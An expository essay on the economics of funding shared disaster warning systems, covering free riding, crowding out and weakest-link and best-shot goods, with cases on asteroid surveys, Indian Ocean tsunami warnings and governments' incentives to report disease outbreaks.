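The best evidence in the paper comes from NATO's shared infrastructure, such as pipelines and supply depots. Members paid agreed percentages of these costs, and the smaller economies tended to pay a larger share of their income (the correlation was −0.54). This fits the theory, because a country that pays only a percentage of each addition gets much more for its money. In the ten-country square-root example, suppose each country pays a tenth of every extra dollar. Each will want spending to rise until b/√G equals one-tenth, which happens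 at G = 100b², the efficient level. The test is confounded, however, because the facilities were all in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries, which gave many smaller members private reasons to pay.

The pattern also did not last. Kwon (1998), in *Retests on the Theory of Collective Action*, reports that the model, which relied mainly on economic size, had lost its predictive power by the 1970s. Critics cited by the website E-International Relations add that large allies gain from spending more, including influence over the others and business for their arms industries. A large country's disproportionate payment by itself is therefore weak evidence of free riding. The United States, for example, would want good tsunami forecasts for Hawaii whether or not anyone else used them.

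### When one gift displaces another

If governments adjust their payments to what others give, new money may replace old money instead of adding to it. The economist Peter Warr proved a version of this in 1983, showing that moving income from one contributor to another leaves total contributions unchanged, provided the transfer is small enough that both still contribute afterwards. *On the private provision of public goods* (1986), by Ted Bergstrom, Larry Blume and Hal Varian, generalised his result.

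Suppose two countries have $90 billion each and, to keep the arithmetic simple, care about warnings far more than any real country does. Each wants its spending on everything else to equal the two countries' combined spending on warnings. Each therefore pays $30 billion for warnings, which brings their combined spending on warnings to $60 billion and leaves each country $60 billion for everything else.

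If $10 billion moves from country A to country B, A cuts its payment to $20 billion and B raises its payment to $40 billion. The total is still $60 billion, and each country still has $60 billion left. This happens because each country chooses the total it wants based on its own income plus the other country's payment. Before the transfer, that sum was 90 + 30 = $120 billion for each country. Afterwards, it is 80 + 40 for A and 100 + 20 for B, which is still $120 billion, so both want the same total as before.

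If an international body taxes each country $10 billion and spends the money on warnings, each country cuts its voluntary payment by $10 billion and total spending does not change. Economists call this crowding out.

The result does not hold for a larger transfer. If $40 billion moves from A to B, A has $50 billion left and stops contributing. B, with $130 billion, pays $65 billion, so total spending on warnings rises. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, stress that neutrality requires the set of contributors to stay the same.

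Money from outside the group also raises the total, though perhaps by a disappointing amount. If a foundation that had never contributed gave $20 billion, the countries in the example would cut their payments by about $13.3 billion, so the total would rise by about $6.7 billion. With ten such countries, the total would rise by only an eleventh of the gift.

Transferring money from countries that pay nothing to those that contribute can increase total spending on a shared system. Faias and colleagues describe a case with one contributor and two non-contributors. If each non-contributor gives the contributor a dollar, the contributor will spend part of the extra $2 on the public good. Everyone gains if that extra spending is worth more than a dollar to each non-contributor. This condition is easier to meet when there are more non-contributors, but they have to act together because none of them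 would gain by giving a dollar alone.

There are other reasons to doubt that displacement is complete. The neutrality result assumes that contributors ignore how their payments affect the relative prices of other goods. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that it can fail when they consider these effects, even if all countries are identical. In Barbieri and Malueg's model, contributors have private information about themselves, and a dollar of public provision can displace less than, exactly, or more than a dollar of gifts.

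The model's predictions about who gives are also wrong. As Faias and colleagues explain, if everyone has the same preferences, all contributors should end up with the same private consumption, however unequal their incomes. In reality, rich and poor people who give to the same charity consume different amounts. They also cite a result by James Andreoni that, when there are many potential contributors, only the richest will give. Yet Mexico paid into the trust fund for shared Earth observation. Many donors presumably care about their own gift as well as the total, because giving satisfies them or brings them influence, so they have less reason to cut back when someone else pays.

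These observations are evidence against full displacement, but they do not show how much displacement occurs. That is hard to measure because a disaster can prompt governments and charities to give more at the same time, which hides any displacement between them. Displacement may also be weakest when people are most afraid. Olson and Zeckhauser note that Britain maintained its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States added more and more forces to the same side. They argue that countries in extreme danger use their allies' help to increase their total protection rather than to cut their own spending.

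### Beneficiaries who cannot pay

Some beneficiaries of a warning system have not been born yet. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), a former research centre at Oxford, described disaster risk reduction as a global public good. It argued that our commitment to future generations should cover all existential risks, meaning those that could permanently limit humanity's chance to flourish.

Samuelson's condition includes the benefits to future people, who cannot help pay for the system now. If they would gain as much as another ten countries in the square-root example, the efficient level of spending rises from 100b² to 400b², or from $2 billion to $8 billion. Voluntary spending remains $20 million unless present governments care enough about their descendants to count some of that benefit as their own.

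Future people gain more from some systems than from others. An asteroid's computed orbit can be useful for decades. A tsunami forecast is useless the next day, though the descendants of the people it saved also benefit from it. Future people have the most at stake in a catastrophe that could end humanity, because extinction would prevent them from existing.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that this argument, taken to its conclusion, would require humanity to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe even if the present generation had to make extreme sacrifices. They conclude that democratic governments cannot base their policies on the argument. They also think it is unnecessary, because standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on reducing catastrophic risk.

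Governments can make future taxpayers pay something by borrowing to build a system that will last. But only present voters can decide to borrow, and they might prefer to spend the money on themselves.

### Neglect that is not free riding

If Shulman and Thornley are right, free riding doesn't fully explain why governments spend too little. National cost-benefit analysis usually counts the benefits to a country's own residents. A government that spends too little even by that standard is neglecting its own interests, regardless of what it hopes other countries will pay.

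*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) argues that people misjudge and mismanage rare catastrophes, the "uncommons" of the title, partly because they have so little experience of them. In the more familiar tragedy of the commons, people who share a resource such as a fishery each have an incentive to take too much. Societies can learn from experience to manage such resources together, but they might get no second chance to learn from the worst catastrophes.

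He identifies three causes of neglect. One is the unavailability heuristic, the tendency to judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind, when an unprecedented catastrophe offers none. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) similarly argues that people rely on emotional memories to assess risk and have none of events they have never experienced. Another is mass numbing, in which concern fails to grow with the number of victims. Someone who would go to great trouble to save one child does not feel a million times as strongly about a million children.

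The remaining cause, underdeterrence, is political and legal. The threat of a lawsuit or a lost election normally gives people a reason to prevent harm, but this threat works poorly when the damage would exceed what they could pay or would destroy the courts and governments that might punish them.

Wiener also observes that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, while the public often worries more than experts about familiar, vivid risks. If so, voters will not press politicians to spend what the experts recommend.

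Beneficiaries can pay too little without free riding. *The Five Neglects*, by Berger, Brown and colleagues, describes people who fail to weigh probabilities or consider all their options even when the costs and benefits are their own. A government that understands the benefit but leaves others to pay needs a different incentive, while one that has never taken the danger seriously needs better information or more foresight.

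### How much free riding explains

The table uses the earlier examples to separate undervaluation from free riding. "Half" means that governments count only half of the true benefit, whether because of numbing, short terms in office or anything else. A "joint decision" means that all countries choose and pay for the system together, which removes free riding.

| Who decides, and how much benefit they count | Square-root example | Logarithmic example | All-or-nothing example |
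|---|---|---|---|
| Joint decision, full benefit | $2 billion | $200 million | Built |
| Joint decision, half | $500 million | $100 million | Built |
| Separate decisions, full benefit | $20 million | $20 million | Built by the large country |
| Separate decisions, half | $5 million | $10 million | Not built |

In the square-root and logarithmic examples, free riding reduces spending much more than counting half the benefit does, but this depends on how much of the benefit governments count. If the ten governments decided jointly but counted only a tenth of the benefit, they would spend $20 million in either example, the same as if they counted all of it but decided separately. Counting only a tenth may be realistic for a catastrophe that nobody alive has seen.

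In the all-or-nothing example, free riding and the other problem together prevent the system from being built, but neither would do so alone. It therefore makes no sense to ask what percentage of the failure free riding explains, and solving either problem would be enough to get the system built.

The history of tsunami warning suggests that free riding is only part of the reason countries pay too little. Free riding alone can't explain why countries around the Indian Ocean set up a warning system only after the 2004 disaster, since they had the same incentive to let others pay before it. After the disaster, everyone had seen what a tsunami could do. Governments may also have reasonably raised their estimates of the danger, and cheaper technology may have helped, so the timing does not prove that they had behaved irrationally before.

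Spending within countries supports the same conclusion. Most of the benefit that Hallegatte expected from better weather services in developing countries would go to local farmers and businesses, so a government has no obvious reason to wait for foreigners to pay. Poverty probably explains some of the shortfall, because even a worthwhile investment can be hard to finance. Neglect of the kind Wiener describes probably explains some of it too.

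Free riding is a better explanation of underfunding for the parts of a system whose benefits cross borders, such as ocean buoys, asteroid searches and the exchange of disease data. Even there, sharing the cost does not correct governments' underestimates of the benefits. If the ten countries in the square-root example agreed to split every dollar equally but still counted only half the benefit, they would vote for $500 million a year, which is a hundred times what they would spend separately but a quarter of what the full benefit would justify.

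## Which systems get built, and by whom

In most of the earlier examples, governments paid into a common fund, and a dollar from Chile helped as much as a dollar from Japan. In many parts of a warning system, contributions combine differently. One good telescope can find an asteroid for everyone, while one country that misses an outbreak can put everyone else at risk. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that the way contributions combine changes each country's incentive to pay. So it also affects which systems countries will build voluntarily.

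### How contributions combine

Hirshleifer started from the summation good, the common pot in the earlier examples, and described two other kinds. The value of a best-shot good depends only on the largest single contribution, so smaller ones add nothing, while the value of a weakest-link good depends only on the smallest. Later authors often add the threshold good, like the pandemic system in the earlier example, which was useless until countries had fully funded it.

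*COVID-19 Activities* (2023), a paper on the economics of pandemic control, illustrates the weakest-link case with two countries that can each pay 5 for a quarantine. If both pay, each gets a benefit of 7. If only one pays, the virus gets in through the other and neither benefits. Each cell below gives country A's net gain, then country B's.

| | B pays nothing | B pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A pays nothing | 0, 0 | 0, −5 |
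| A pays 5 | −5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither country can free ride, because a country that pays nothing gets nothing. But both may hold back if each doubts that the other will pay. A country gains on average from paying only if it thinks the other is more than five-sevenths (about 71 per cent) likely to pay. Hirshleifer thought the weakest-link rule could explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their part.

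The weakest-link case is much harder when some countries are poor. If B can't afford its share, A would have to spend 10 for a benefit of 7, so it won't. A country that valued the quarantine at 28 could cover itself and four poor countries for 25 and still gain 3, but adding a fifth poor country would turn that into a loss of 2. Other rich countries could help, but each would prefer to let the rest pay, so free riding becomes a problem again.

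In the same paper's best-shot example, one unit of an activity such as vaccine research costs 5 and gives each country a benefit of 7. Two units from the same country cost 10 and give each country 13, but one unit from each country gives each only 7. If B does nothing, A does best by buying two units, which gives A a net benefit of 3 and B a benefit of 13 at no cost. If both buy two units, each has a net benefit of 3, but one country's spending of 10 is wasted.

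The country that pays also buys too little. Suppose a third unit would cost another 5 and give each country another 4. The two countries together would gain 8, but A would gain only 4, so it would not buy the unit. B could not solve this by buying one unit itself, because it would have to buy all three to add anything. B could give A the money instead, but that would require an agreement. Hirshleifer concluded that voluntary provision tends to fall furthest short for best-shot goods, less for summation goods, and least for weakest-link goods.

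Even when any one country would be willing to do the whole job, each may wait for another to do it. *COVID-19 Activities* gives the example of isolating a new virus, which costs 10 and brings every country a benefit of 15, while every country loses 20 if nobody does it. If identical countries decide separately, each acting with the probability that leaves the others indifferent between acting and waiting, the chance that nobody acts is about 8 per cent with two countries and 22 per cent with six. Failure is therefore more likely when more countries are able to act.

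Laboratory experiments support Hirshleifer's ranking. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), participants contributed in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed that free riding is least for weakest-link goods and greatest for best-shot ones. According to the Richmond Fed's *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015), participants also gave more to every kind of good than simple theory predicted. Finance ministries may be less generous than laboratory volunteers, so the ranking probably predicts what governments will do better than the amounts do.

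### Classifying the parts of a warning system

A single warning system provides several kinds of good. The table's rows on disease are based on published classifications, and the other rows apply the same definitions to the systems described earlier.

| Part | How contributions combine | What this means for funding |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for asteroids | Mostly best-shot, though extra telescopes add some discoveries | One country can pay for most of it |
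| Identifying a new virus | Best-shot | One capable laboratory is enough, but others may wait for it |
| Tsunami forecasts and asteroid orbits | Best-shot, with a second calculation useful as a check | A few centres can serve everyone |
| Deep-ocean buoys | Summation, but a buoy near the fault counts for more | Countries near the danger have more reason to pay |
| Data exchange | Threshold | Early members need to believe that others will join |
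| Detecting outbreaks | Weakest-link or threshold, depending on the author | Rich countries may have to pay for poor ones |
| Sirens and drills | They do not combine, because each set serves one country | Each country pays for its own |

*COVID-19 Activities* classes outbreak tracking as a weakest-link good, but the tracing of individual cases and their contacts as a threshold good. Brown and Susskind (2020), in *International cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic*, class disease surveillance as a threshold good because scientists can understand how a virus is spreading once enough countries track it.

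These classifications partly concern different tasks. Data from enough countries will show how a known disease is spreading, even if some countries send nothing. But the first cases of a new disease can be caught only if the country where it starts is watching for them, and nobody knows in advance which country that will be.

Neither label fits that second task very well. Suppose an outbreak is equally likely to start in any of 100 countries, and 90 of them have good surveillance. The system will catch 90 per cent of outbreaks at their source, but under a strict weakest-link rule it would count as no better than its worst member. Before an outbreak, surveillance is closer to a weighted sum, with more weight on countries where new diseases are more likely to emerge. *COVID-19 Activities* also describes goods of this kind. On this view, a surveillance fund can do a lot of good without every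 country taking part, provided the money reaches places where outbreaks are likely and monitoring is poor.

Many countries do too little to watch for and prepare for emerging diseases. Joshua Michaud, who analysed disease surveillance as a global public good, found that national capacities were generally weak and attributed this to countries making decisions separately. He recommended institutions that build on the incentive countries already have to protect themselves. That incentive won't be enough where governments lack the money. Brown and Susskind cite WHO figures from 2020 showing that almost 30 per cent of countries had no national plan to prepare for and respond to COVID-19, well after the disease had become a danger to all of them.

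### Public goods that need no treaty

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by how much cooperation they need. (This is a different Barrett from the one whose method for valuing information appeared earlier.) "Single best efforts" need the least, because one country or a small group can supply them. Aggregate efforts, such as slowing climate change, need more. Weakest links, such as eradicating a disease, need every country.

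Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, gives satellite navigation and a system for diverting asteroids as examples of single best efforts. Like the large country in the all-or-nothing example, one country gains enough from such a system to justify paying for it alone, so nobody needs a treaty to raise the money.

Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* uses the hypothetical example of a massive asteroid that astronomers know will hit the Earth in 25 years. Any country able to deflect it would gain far more than the cost, so the only real doubt is whether the technology would work.

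This is compatible with Hirshleifer's result that best-shot goods do worst, although the two seem to conflict. The asteroid example involves a job of fixed size with an enormous benefit. Hirshleifer's result matters more when the country that pays can choose how much to provide, such as how large a telescope to build or how many nights to observe.

Anomaly objects that even efforts a single country could make alone will tend to fall short without coordination, because leaders would rather another capable country paid. For asteroids, at least, there are few other capable countries to wait for. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) counted five countries able to launch interplanetary missions (the United States, Russia, India, Japan and China), plus the European Space Agency. It concluded that the nearly 190 other UN members could not defend themselves and depended on international cooperation.

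A search for asteroids is also harder to fund than the deflection of one already heading for Earth. A government considering a search has to discount the benefit by the small chance that there is anything dangerous to find. Iwry's *Collective Action Problems in Planetary Defense* lists several difficulties, including long time horizons, expense, and the need for countries to trust each other with sensitive information. A country's willingness to deflect a known asteroid is therefore weak evidence that it will pay to look for unknown ones.

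### Asteroid surveys and their main payer

The United States almost certainly pays for most of the search for near-Earth asteroids. Surveys funded by NASA have made well over 90 per cent of all discoveries. The US share of spending is harder to state, because other countries often contribute telescope time and astronomers' salaries out of general science budgets.

This has not been enough to finish NASA's asteroid survey on time. In 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, but the survey was still incomplete when Garretson (2021) reviewed it in *Clarifying the Planetary Defense Mission*. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* reports that there are about 25,000 such asteroids and that astronomers have found fewer than half.

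NASA's main answer is NEO Surveyor, the first space telescope built specifically to find hazardous asteroids and comets. In 2022 NASA committed to a total cost of about $1.2 billion. The telescope will detect the heat that asteroids give off, so it can find dark ones, and it can look closer to the Sun than telescopes on the ground. (The B612 Foundation, a charity, once planned an infrared telescope of its own.)

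NASA's NEO Surveyor will launch no earlier than September 2027 (Wall, 2025, *NASA picks SpaceX rocket to launch asteroid threat hunter NEO Surveyor*). It aims to find at least two-thirds of the undiscovered near-Earth objects over 140 metres within five years. If half are still missing when it starts, meeting that goal would bring the catalogue to about 83 per cent complete, and telescopes on the ground would add more.

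Other countries will get the results without paying for the telescope. Global Science's *Un nuovo ‘investigatore’ di asteroidi* explains that the mission's data centre will report moving objects to the Minor Planet Center, and that planetary-defence groups around the world can then use the data.

The telescope is worth its price to the United States alone only if enough of the benefit stays there. An impact could happen anywhere, so a country's share of the expected harm is roughly its share of the people and property at risk. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population and about a quarter of its economy. If it gets a quarter of the benefit, the telescope pays for itself as long as it is worth at least $4.8 billion to the world. If it gets 4 per cent, the telescope has to be worth at least $30 billion. Congress probably also values the science, the prestige and the jobs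 at contractors, so its support doesn't show that the telescope meets either threshold.

With one payer, governments don't have to agree on shares of the $1.2 billion, and no country can delay the launch by missing a payment. Other governments have still found agreements useful for coordination. Moskowitz reported in *Astronaut Sounds Alarm On Asteroids* that in 2013 the UN General Assembly approved a system for countries to share information about incoming objects.

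The world's asteroid search is at risk from budget disputes in Washington that have little to do with asteroids. NASA's budget request for 2023 sharply cut the telescope's funding and delayed its launch from 2026 to 2028. For 2027, the White House asked Congress to cut NASA's total budget by 23 per cent and its science budget by 46 per cent. The table shows the response so far, in billions of dollars.

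| | NASA total | NASA science |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, as enacted | 24.4 | 7.3 |
| 2027, White House request | 18.8 | 3.9 |
| 2027, House committee | 24.4 | 6.0 |
| 2027, Senate subcommittee | 24.9 | 7.4 |

The House committee's bill also includes at least $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor, nearly a quarter of the telescope's total cost, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. The Senate figures come from Smith's *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (2026). Neither chamber had passed its bill by mid-November 2026. In September, Congress cleared a stopgap bill to fund the government until 11 December (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026).

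The White House request funded NEO Surveyor. Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, counted 53 other science missions that would probably end, and noted that missions close to launch had kept their funding. Nearly half of the 53 had completed their original missions and were on extensions. NEO Surveyor could also be on an extension, and so more vulnerable to cuts, after its five-year survey, when it might still be finding asteroids.

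Other countries have no vote in these decisions. If the United States lost interest, as it did in the World Health Organization when it withdrew, they could build their own telescope, but that would take years. A second, smaller survey would provide some insurance, but it looks wasteful on a strict best-shot view, so it is hard to fund while the first one is working.

### The Indian Ocean before and after 2004

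The United States began searching for asteroids without first suffering a catastrophic impact, whereas countries around the Indian Ocean acted only after the December 2004 tsunami. The tsunami took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka and about seven to reach Somalia, so a forecast could have saved many people in both countries.

Scientists had asked for better warnings. In 1998 the Thai meteorologist Smith Dharmasaroja warned that a tsunami could strike Thailand's west coast and called for sirens, but some officials feared this would frighten tourists. In 2003 Phil Cummins, a seismologist at Geoscience Australia, urged the intergovernmental group responsible for the Pacific system to extend it to the Indian Ocean. The group agreed only to study the idea.

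The equipment would not have been very expensive. At the old price of $1 million each, twenty deep-ocean buoys would have cost $20 million, or about $740,000 for each of the 27 countries that later joined the system. Tide gauges, communications, training and maintenance would have added to the cost.

After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, Japan and the United States supplied interim warnings from their Pacific centres. Germany gave about €45 million towards a system for Indonesia, and Australia budgeted A$69 million (about US$50 million at the time) over four years for its own system. India built a centre in Hyderabad. Australia, India and Indonesia now each run a forecast centre that serves the whole region, and their governments pay most of the running costs.

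Free riding could explain why nobody built an Indian Ocean tsunami warning system before 2004, but so could a belief that the danger was remote. About three-quarters of the deaths in the tsunami that year were in Indonesia, mostly on coasts that the wave reached too soon for an ocean-wide forecast to help much. Roughly 60,000 people died in other countries.

Suppose a shared forecast would have saved half of those people, and such a wave comes once every 500 years. At $150,000 per life, the top of the range Hallegatte used, the forecast is worth $9 million a year on average, even without counting property damage. If the system costs $5 million a year, the countries should build it. But if three countries share the benefit equally, each gains only $3 million a year, so none will build it alone.

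If the same governments believe that the wave comes once every 1,000 years, they will put the total benefit at $4.5 million a year and will not build the system even if they decide together. In this example, either deciding separately or believing the wave is this rare would be enough to prevent the system, so the absence of one before 2004 doesn't show which was responsible.

Other evidence suggests that the belief mattered more. Free riding doesn't explain why a country would neglect cheap precautions that mainly protect its own people. Yet when the Pacific centre in Honolulu detected the 2004 earthquake, it had no list of officials to call in Indian Ocean countries. Any of those governments could have arranged to be listed for almost nothing, without waiting for another country to pay.

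Governments' later actions also fit this explanation. Three governments paid for forecast centres, although one centre could have served the region. Australia alone budgeted more than twice the price of twenty buoys, though its system also covered its Pacific coast. If governments had held back mainly because they hoped others would pay, these three would more likely have waited for one another. Some of the duplication may reflect national pride or a sensible wish for a backup, but those motives existed before 2004 too.

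The Pacific has a similar history. The United States opened its warning centre in Hawaii in 1949, three years after a tsunami killed 159 people there. Pacific governments set up their coordinating group in 1965, five years after an earthquake in Chile caused a tsunami that killed people in Hawaii and Japan. The Indian Ocean had a tsunami disaster in 1883, when the eruption of Krakatoa killed about 36,000 people, but by 2004 this was beyond living memory.

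Free riding may be a bigger problem for maintenance than for construction. After the 2018 Palu tsunami, Sutopo Purwo Nugroho, the spokesman for Indonesia's disaster agency, said that none of the country's tsunami buoys had worked since 2012. The buoys would have given little warning of a local wave like Palu's. Their readings would have been more useful to countries farther away, but Indonesia had to pay for repairs.

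## Why a country may not report what it detects

Deep-ocean sensors send their readings to warning centres automatically, but the first evidence of a new disease usually goes to the government of the country where it appears. A government that reports an outbreak may face travel bans and lose exports, so it may withhold the report or avoid looking for outbreaks. Paying for its laboratories won't secure a warning in either case. Surveillance is partly a weakest-link good, so one government's failure to report can leave every other country exposed.

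In 1991 Peru reported a cholera outbreak, and its South American neighbours immediately banned its food. Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in illness and lost work, according to Malani and Laxminarayan (2007). Their paper, *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, models when a government in this position will report.

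### A model of the decision to report

The model is a game between a source country, where an outbreak may begin, its trading partners, and WHO. It has five steps:

1. WHO offers to subsidise surveillance, and the country decides how much of its own money to spend on it.
2. An outbreak, meaning a small local cluster of infections, may begin. The country is more likely to detect it if it has spent more on surveillance.
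3. If the country detects an outbreak, it decides whether to report it.
4. If it reports, WHO sends medical help and trading partners impose sanctions, such as import bans and travel restrictions.
5. The outbreak either dies out or becomes an epidemic. Medical help makes an epidemic less likely, and sanctions limit its spread abroad.

WHO cares about deaths everywhere, but the source country and its partners each consider only their own losses. Partners therefore impose harsher sanctions than they would if they also bore the source country's losses. WHO can't stop them or punish a country for not reporting.

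The country will report if

S ≤ (a − b) × y

where S is what the sanctions would cost it, a is the chance that the outbreak becomes an epidemic without outside help, b is the chance with help, and y is the epidemic's cost to the country. In the original model y is a number of deaths, so comparing it with sanctions requires putting a price on each life.

Suppose an epidemic would cost the country $4 billion, and reporting would bring outside help that cuts the chance of one from 20 to 5 per cent. Reporting would then save the country an expected $600 million, which is 15 per cent of $4 billion. If the resulting sanctions cost $790 million, as much as Peru's lost sales, the country will stay silent unless someone pays it at least $190 million.

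The table shows how this changes with compensation and with other assumptions (in millions of dollars).

| Case | Value of outside help | Cost of reporting, after compensation | Gain from reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 600 | 790 | −190 |
| Compensation of 190 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Compensation of 390 | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| Help cuts the risk only to 15% | 200 | 790 | −590 |
| Government counts half its country's loss | 300 | 790 | −490 |

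Compensation of $190 million makes the country willing to report outbreaks, but gives it no reason to look for them. In the model, a country spends on surveillance only so that it can report outbreaks and get help with them, and at $190 million it gains nothing overall by reporting. With compensation of $390 million, the country gains $200 million from each outbreak it detects. If outbreaks begin in 5 per cent of years, raising the detection rate by ten percentage points is then worth $1 million a year to the country.

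Other countries could easily afford this. If the epidemic would cost them $20 billion, cutting its probability by 15 percentage points is worth $3 billion to them. But each would prefer the others to pay, and Malani and Laxminarayan point out that free riding discourages such payments.

The example probably overstates how much a country gains by staying silent. Lost sales are larger than lost income, because a country that exports less food also spends less on producing it. Silence may also only delay sanctions, since a full epidemic is hard to hide. An earlier version of the model, from Laxminarayan and Malani's *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (2006), includes the sanctions that an epidemic would bring. If those sanctions also cost $790 million, the total loss from an epidemic rises to $4.79 billion and reporting is worth about $719 million. The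 country would then need only about $71 million in compensation.

The earlier version also shows why surveillance grants can disappoint. A country cuts its own spending by a dollar for every dollar it receives, so the total rises only if the grant is larger than what the country would have spent anyway. This is probably true of many poor countries, which spend very little on surveillance, so grants may well help them detect more outbreaks. But the grant doesn't make them any more willing to report, because they decide whether to report after the money is spent.

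WHO could instead require the country to let WHO's doctors do the testing, so that WHO would see every result. A government that wanted to avoid sanctions would then have a reason to cut its own surveillance further, so WHO's doctors would find less.

### Sanctions based on suspicion

Trading partners know that countries can miss or hide outbreaks, so they sometimes impose sanctions before anyone reports a human case. In 2005 Vietnam banned poultry imports from 16 countries because of bird flu. After the United States found mad cow disease in 2003, its beef exports fell by 80 per cent, even though no people were infected.

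Malani and Laxminarayan found that these "preemptive" sanctions encourage reporting. If the country in the example would lose $200 million to suspicion even if it stayed silent, reporting would add only $590 million to its losses. Outside help is worth $600 million, so the country would report.

WHO monitors news reports and other informal signs of outbreaks, and a rumour can lead partners to impose sanctions on a country that has reported nothing. The country then has less to lose by confirming the outbreak and getting help.

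Suspicion also gives low-risk countries a reason to accept inspections. Suppose sanctions cost $500 million, and three countries have yearly outbreak risks of 1, 5 and 6 per cent. If partners know only the average risk, 4 per cent, suspicion costs each country an average of $20 million a year. If an inspector could verify that a country had no outbreak, the country would face sanctions only when it had one. This would cost the safest country an average of $5 million a year, so it would accept inspection. The other two have an average risk of 5.5 per cent, so suspicion would then cost each of them $27.5 million a year. Under inspection, the 5 per cent country would lose only $25 million, so it would accept too, and only the riskiest country would refuse.

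This depends on inspectors who detect every outbreak and whom everyone trusts. It also ignores medical help.

### Why better tests can reduce reporting

More accurate tests should improve warnings, but in the 2007 model they can also make a government less willing to issue them, because a more credible report brings harsher sanctions. A government's silence also becomes more reassuring, so partners reduce the sanctions they impose on suspicion alone. Both changes make reporting less attractive relative to staying silent.

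The table illustrates this with invented sanctions, keeping the $600 million value of help in a real outbreak (money in millions of dollars).

| | Less accurate test | More accurate test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a positive result is a real outbreak | 60% | 90% |
| Value of outside help | 360 | 540 |
| Sanctions after a report | 400 | 600 |
| Sanctions without a report | 100 | 50 |
| Extra cost of reporting | 300 | 550 |
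| Gain from reporting | 60 | −10 |

The value of help and the sanctions after a report both rise by half, in proportion to the accuracy of a positive result. The country stops reporting because it now faces less severe consequences if it stays silent.

WHO would probably send more help in response to a more credible report, though. If the extra help cut the risk of an epidemic to 4 per cent instead of 5, the help would be worth $576 million and the country would still report. But it would gain $90 million from detecting a real outbreak, compared with $300 million under the old test, so it might spend less on surveillance.

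Malani and Laxminarayan prove that better tests reduce spending on detection only if sanctions respond strongly enough to outweigh the additional help. Reporting and deaths could each rise or fall. Countries would also spend more on ruling out false alarms, for instance by repeating positive tests, because a false alarm would cost them more.

The result also depends on assuming that WHO and the trading partners can't coordinate, and that the game is played only once, so nobody gains a reputation for honesty. Another assumption is that the country can't contain an outbreak without outside help. This matters because a government with good hospitals of its own would want to know about an outbreak even if it planned to hide it.

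The result also depends on how the model treats sanctions. Laxminarayan and Malani's 2006 version concludes that fewer false positives would encourage reporting, because a false alarm brings sanctions without any useful help. Its basic model treats the cost of sanctions as fixed, which probably explains much of the difference. *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011), the published article, claims only in its abstract that better detection "may not promote" disclosure. That possibility is a good reason to examine reporting incentives before buying new tests, but it does little to justify keeping the old ones.

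### Evidence from meningitis

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) tested whether incentives affect reporting, using meningitis records from 54 African countries. After a meningitis outbreak at the 1987 Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated and reportedly concentrated its checks on travellers from countries where the disease was common. This gave governments a reason to report no cases. After a large African outbreak in 1996, WHO helped set up a scheme that supplied subsidised vaccine to countries whose reported cases passed a threshold, which gave them a reason to report.

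Reporting followed the incentives. Under the Saudi rule, an additional 5 per cent of the countries, or between two and three, stopped reporting any cases each year compared with the earlier trend. Under the vaccine scheme, the share that reported cases rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Measles reporting showed no similar changes, but when it is used as a comparison, the decline under the Saudi rule shrinks to 3.4 points a year and is statistically weak.

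Reporting fell mainly outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a history of outbreaks. Countries in the belt could hardly have convinced Saudi Arabia that they had no cases. This pattern also counts against the idea that vaccination had reduced the disease, since that should have lowered reporting in the belt too.

The increase is harder to interpret because WHO standardised meningitis reporting when the vaccine scheme began. Laxminarayan and colleagues argue that better procedures should have increased reporting most in the belt, but it rose more outside it. They acknowledge that an observational study can't prove cause and effect. The study is still the best evidence that a reward for reporting can work. The reward was vaccine, which governments could use immediately.

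### SARS, Omicron and Ebola

Health authorities in China's Guangdong province told the national health ministry about a cluster of unusual pneumonia in November 2002. China did not tell WHO until early February 2003, and kept WHO's teams out of Guangdong until early April. The disease, SARS, had killed more than 800 people by June, according to Laxminarayan and Malani's *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* (2009).

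The delay fits the model's prediction that a government may hide an outbreak to avoid sanctions, though it doesn't show that this was China's motive. Even when a government does report an outbreak, the report is of limited use if it withholds what it learns next. China had told WHO about the pneumonia before an infected doctor from Guangdong carried SARS to a Hong Kong hotel in late February. By then Chinese scientists also had evidence that a new coronavirus was responsible, but WHO could not confirm this until mid-April.

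In 2021, scientists in Botswana and South Africa isolated and described COVID-19's Omicron variant. Other countries responded with travel bans on all of southern Africa, which devastated the region's tourism revenue, according to Think Global Health's *Could Economic Incentives Encourage Faster Outbreak Reporting?* (2026). The simple reporting condition doesn't explain well why the two countries reported the variant. The virus had already spread worldwide, so medical help was unlikely to contain a new variant, and under the model the countries had little to gain from reporting it. Scientific norms and a wish to warn others may have mattered more than the expected cost.

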